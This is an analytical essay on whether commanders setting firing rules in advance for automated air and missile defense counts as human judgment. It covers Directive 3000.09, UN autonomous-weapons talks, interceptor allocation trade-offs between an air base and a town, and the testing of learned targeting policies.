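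The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision kept the phrase unchanged and calls it a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the decision to keep it as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity. The ambiguity is useful to the Pentagon because the same phrase can cover both a rifle scope and a missile defense system. For air defense, it leaves whoever writes the doctrine to decide whether setting the rules in advance counts as human judgment over each engagement.

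### New texts in 2025 and 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review the new version every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "human judgment." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A crew that only watches an automatic battery, ready to stop it, could meet that definition.

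A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what the Pentagon would do if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that senators have responded with their own provisions. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the annual defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI helps plan attacks, but the bill doesn't describe what that judgment would involve.

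Other governments use similar phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight," NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility, and 42 states argued in September 2025 for "meaningful human control."

A United Nations group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible treaty. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). The experts' chair told a United Nations (2026) meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number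 of states at 128.

The most detailed public account of the draft is the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. It describes a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also required human judgment and control, testing in realistic and varied conditions, and systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, Turkey's delegate said the wording on judgment and control set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

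The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 16–20, 2026, was the next chance to move from the elements to negotiations. The ICRC wanted negotiations to begin in 2027.

Also in November, the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account, which called for keeping AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that month, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Even a written version would settle little for air defense, because "involved" could describe either a person who presses a button or one who wrote the rule the week before.

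### The case for judgment in advance

Suppose a commander expects a missile attack on an air base from the northeast during the next 12 hours. Civilian aircraft have left the area, and friendly ones are using a known corridor. The commander orders the battery to fire two interceptors at anything that comes from the northeast on a ballistic path toward the base. When the raid starts, the crew learns the number of missiles and their arrival times, but almost nothing that would affect the decision to shoot them down.

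On this view, the commander judged better the evening before than anyone with six seconds per missile could during the raid. The commander had time to ask a lawyer, check the corridor, argue with the staff and change the order. The commander also signed the order, so an inquiry can find out who chose it and on what information.

Armies have long set rules for the use of force in advance. A standing order to a sentry sets out when to open fire, and the officer who gave it shares responsibility for the shot. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) found that control of planned airstrikes is spread over many people, most of whom finish their part before the aircraft takes off. Others have picked the target, reviewed the law and estimated the harm to civilians, and the pilot relies heavily on their work. If that counts as human control of an airstrike, it's hard to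 explain why setting the rules for a missile defense in advance wouldn't count too.

Scharre's account of Aegis in *Army of None* supports the same conclusion. The crews he met saw doctrine statements as a way to put the captain's intentions into the system, and they activated the statements selectively. He contrasts them with Patriot units of 2003, which relied more on the software's output. Both had similar automation, but the Aegis crews knew much better what they had set theirs to do.

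### The case against

Programming a firing rule into software differs from giving a standing order, because a person who receives an order can see when it doesn't fit. A sentry ordered to fire on any vehicle that runs the barrier may still hold fire if the vehicle is an ambulance with its siren on. Software applies the rule to every track that matches, including those that would have made the rule's author hesitate.

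Scharre distinguishes three roles a person can have in an engagement. The first is operating the weapon, which software may do better. The second is judging whether the force is justified, much of which a commander can do beforehand. The third is acting as a fail-safe who stops the weapon when something has gone wrong. Nobody can do this in advance, because it requires noticing problems the plan did not cover.

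Supervision is supposed to fill the gap, but Bode and Watts (2021) concluded in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation had gradually reduced many operators to a minimal role. They examined 28 air defense systems and several shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft. They also worry that governments, by using such systems for decades, have made this minimal control seem normal and acceptable. If they are right, citing Patriot as proof that supervision works would be circular.

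Approving each launch may not ensure human judgment either. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported critics' warnings at a September hearing in Washington that AI targeting could move faster than people can check it. Air defense has long had this problem. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous when an operator selects each target, even if the operator presses "engage" every six seconds without understanding any of the tracks. If a commander instead spends a week designing a careful rule for automatic mode, the weapon counts as autonomous, which policy treats as riskier.

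Supporters of advance judgment can reply that the software should be compared with what a real person would notice in the time available. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg made the final decision themselves and got it wrong. The reply is fair about speed, but it doesn't justify the software's rule. It shows that in some engagements neither a rule set in advance nor a judgment on the spot is sound, and the options then are to hold fire or accept the risk openly.

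The claim that whoever writes a rule answers for it also has little support in practice. After the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who hadn't aborted the interceptor. No public account mentions a reprimand for whoever had decided that batteries should run in automatic mode. If responsibility is part of the argument for advance judgment, inquiries also have to examine the people who set the rules.

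### Firing at a missile, and at what may be an aircraft

Neither argument holds for every decision in a launch order, because those decisions differ in how much can change after someone writes the rule.

The easiest decision to make in advance is whether to fire at an incoming missile. The ICRC argues for restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature," and it lists missiles among them. Its contrasting example is a civilian bus that carried soldiers yesterday and carries commuters today, so its status depends on how it is being used at the moment of the strike. A missile in flight stays a military object until it lands, has no crew and can't surrender. A commander who decides in advance that a battery should shoot down missiles aimed at the base will therefore learn almost nothing about the missiles later that could change the decision.

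No one can judge whether a given track is a missile until the track appears. When the F/A-18 was shot down, the rule in force was to fire at ballistic missiles, which was sensible, but the track was false. Few other objects fall toward a base at 3 kilometers a second, so identifying a ballistic missile depends mostly on the quality of the sensors, which testers can measure beforehand. Cruise missiles and drones fly at the speeds of ordinary aircraft, so a rule about when to fire at them is also partly a rule about when to fire at aircraft.

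The facts that matter about an aircraft can change from minute to minute. It may be a friendly jet with a dead transponder, an airliner off its route, or an enemy jet whose pilot is trying to defect. The ICRC's proposed limits wouldn't rule out automatic fire at an enemy fighter, since a fighter is also military by nature, so the danger is misidentification.

How sure a crew should be before it fires depends on what else the track might be. Suppose a track is either an anti-radiation missile, which would kill five soldiers on average, or a friendly jet with two people aboard. Counting only lives, and assuming the interceptor works equally well against both, firing makes sense if the chance that the track is hostile is above 2 / (2 + 5), or 29 percent. If the alternative is an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 200 / (200 + 5), or about 98 percent. A single rule therefore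 can't suit both cases. The commander can write separate rules for closed and open airspace, but an airliner can still enter a combat area, as Flight 655 did when it flew over a naval battle. Real crews would also consider more than the number of lives.

With an aircraft, unlike a ballistic missile, the crew can learn more before firing by calling headquarters, querying the aircraft again or waiting to see whether it turns. These steps take time and working communications. When the crew has neither, requiring it to approve the engagement gives it no new information to base the decision on.

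### Choosing the number of interceptors

A person in the middle of a raid is a poor judge of whether to fire two or three interceptors at each missile. A staff can calculate the right number calmly beforehand from p, the size of the raid and the stock of interceptors. Having an operator approve each launch adds very little, because the operator sees one missile at a time, and firing a third interceptor at it leaves fewer for later missiles that aren't on the screen.

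The number of interceptors to fire at each missile goes out of date quickly, as it did when U.S. Patriot stocks shrank in 2026. Once stocks run low, a doctrine that a staff wrote when launchers were full reflects their judgment of a situation that no longer exists. A rule with conditions, such as "two per missile, or one if the stock falls below 40," lasts longer because its author planned for a shortage.

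Directive 3000.09 barely addresses this decision. Its safeguards are mainly meant to prevent *unintended engagements*, meaning force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack. A battery that fires eight interceptors at one missile is still attacking the target its commander intended, so the excess fire is not an unintended engagement.

### An air base weighted 10 and a town weighted 8

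Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two identical missiles are coming. One is headed for an air base with a value weight of 10, the other for a town with a weight of 8. The interceptor has a 0.7 probability of stopping either missile, and a missile that gets through destroys its target's full value. The assignment formula minimizes the expected loss.

| Where the interceptor goes | Chance the base is hit | Chance the town is hit | Expected loss |
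|---|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for the base | 30% | 100% | 11.0 |
| Missile heading for the town | 100% | 30% | 12.4 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 65% | 65% | 11.7 |

The software fires at the missile heading for the base. Whoever entered values of 10 for the base and 8 for the town has already decided that the town will be hit, and would have decided the same thing by entering 9.9 or 1 for the town. The officer may have meant that the town was nearly as important as the base, but when there is one interceptor too few, the town gets no protection.

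With a second interceptor, each missile would get one, because the weights are so close. So weights that are harmless in a small raid can be decisive in a large one, and a staff that checks them only against small raids won't notice.

When the system recommends intercepting a missile headed for the base, any sensible operator approves. The operator exercises judgment over each engagement this way, but not over leaving the town undefended, unless they look further down the list and have time to think about it.

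The estimated kill probability, p, matters as much as the weights. If p falls below 0.56 against the missile aimed at the base and stays at 0.7 against the one aimed at the town, the software switches to defending the town, because 0.56 × 10 equals 0.7 × 8. An engineer who revises a kill probability for one approach angle may be choosing between a town and an air base without knowing that either is involved.

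If the places have equal weights, as in Hosein and Athans's raid, perhaps nobody chose between them. The software then picks according to a detail such as the order in which a clerk entered them. Patriot's 1987 ranking broke such ties by timing, so the outcome in effect depended on geography.

The coin toss in the table raises the expected loss by 0.7, about 6 percent, but gives the town a 35 percent chance of escaping. Some people would think that fairer, and others would find it absurd to gamble with an air base whose jets might prevent the next raid. Minimizing the expected loss rules out the coin toss, and a commander who has seen only the two weights may not know that people could disagree about that.

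The policy texts fit this decision poorly because they regulate the use of force, and here the town is harmed because the defense did not use force. Judgment in advance still matters most for this decision, since few crews could make it in two minutes and almost none should have to. Under U.S. Army doctrine, the joint force commander sets the protection levels, which gives the responsibility to someone of the right rank. But one of the Army's criteria is importance to the campaign, and a town can score low on it for reasons unrelated to its population. A civilian government, and the host country if the town is abroad, should see what the protection levels imply before the commander approves them.

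CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would help here because reviewers would examine the program that allocates interceptors as well as the missile it launches. They would still have to examine the numbers people enter into the program.

### What would make judgment in advance real

Writing a rule should count as human judgment over the engagements that follow if its author could foresee roughly what the rule would do. Four conditions affect whether the author could.

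The commander has to be able to predict which tracks the rule will match and what the software will do with each. Before the war, someone could have run ordinary flight paths through the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, counted the matches, and discovered that a descending Tornado fit. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review, but a commander needs a more local test that uses the current week's settings and air traffic.

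**Limits of time and place.** The directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. It sets no maximum, but the risk grows the longer a rule is active. If a lost or silent friendly aircraft enters the defended zone once every 100 hours on average, a rule that is active for one hour has a 1 percent chance of meeting one. Over a day, the chance is 21 percent, and over a month it is practically certain. A commander who reactivates the rule each day, after checking the flight schedule, judges 30 situations a month instead of one. Smaller zones also reduce the risk, because fewer friendly aircraft stray into them.

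A general can judge the weights and kill probabilities better by seeing how the software performs on sample raids than by reading a column of numbers. A report on those raids would list which places the software leaves undefended, how often, and how small a change in the inputs would reverse the result. The general could then accept or refuse settings under which, for example, a town is hit in every raid with more than nine missiles.

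Reviewers also need current estimates of p, and even the Pentagon's test office lacked the Army's data for Patriot. Staffing is another constraint, since the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office may not be responsible for reviewing firing doctrine, but it's hard to name another that is obviously doing it.

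The directive's monitoring requirements have a gap for defenses against saturation attacks. For weapons that go through senior review, officials must check that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, in how crews use the weapon, and in "data inputs," which could well include weights and kill probabilities. Defenses against saturation attacks are exempt from that review. The directive requires monitoring them for changes in the system's design or its environment, and a staff officer who changes a town's weight from 8 to 3 has arguably changed neither.

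A duty to update the doctrine needs a trigger, even a crude one, because people under attack put off revisions. Suppose a unit assumes that each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of hitting and fires two at each missile, so 9 percent of missiles should get through. The unit could agree beforehand to review the doctrine if five or more of the first 20 missiles get through. If the chance really is 0.7 and the shots are independent, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. If the chance has dropped to 0.5, it would happen 59 percent of the time, so the unit would need to keep counting after the first 20 in case they don't reveal the drop.

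These conditions are easiest to meet for ballistic missiles aimed at a military base in closed airspace, and hardest to meet in open airspace with mixed traffic. In open airspace with mixed traffic, the case against relying on advance judgment is strong enough that crews should approve engagements of targets that might be aircraft, even if some threats get through as a result.

### When nobody wrote the rule

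A policy learned from many simulated attacks has no author who can explain it in the way the author of a written rule can. Engineers chose the simulator and the reward, but nobody decided that a track of a certain speed and angle should get three interceptors. The commander who switches the policy on can't read it to find out what it will do, which makes the first condition, predictable behavior, harder to meet.

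Defenders of the policy reply that people can test it. Suppose the standard is that it should wrongly engage fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000, roughly the rate of false alarms per sortie in Iraq in 2003. If it makes no error in 60,000 simulated flights, testers can be 95 percent confident that it meets the standard. A computer may be able to run that many overnight. Testers can also search deliberately for flights that make the policy fail. Written rules usually get less scrutiny, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was following written criteria that produced an unexpected result.

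The reply is good, but the 95 percent applies only to flights like those in the simulator. The tests would have covered the Tornado's combination of faults only if someone had thought to simulate it. Testers of a written rule can miss such cases too, but they can also read the rule and look for other aircraft whose flight would match it. A learned policy may respond oddly to a case that falls between two tested ones, with no sign of the problem beforehand. Each retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so the directive requires new testing after changes to a system.

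Testing also can't satisfy every requirement. The draft that the ICRC describes calls for systems to be traceable and explainable as well as predictable and reliable, and investigators can't use 60,000 clean runs to explain why another run went wrong.

One workable compromise is to put a learned policy inside written limits. The policy could choose launchers and the number of interceptors, while ordinary code blocks any launch at a track labeled friendly or unknown, any salvo of more than four, and any shot that would use up the reserve. Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation similarly checked the language model's list before using it. The commander would then need to foresee only what the limits allow, and could judge that in advance much like any other rule.

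Limits of this kind don't settle which place goes undefended. The training reward has to include the values of the base and the town, so somebody still enters 10 and 8. But those values now affect the outcome only through training, and the trained policy might abandon the town in some raids and the base in others, for reasons nobody can work out from the values alone. The commander would have to run the sample raids to see how the values had affected the policy.
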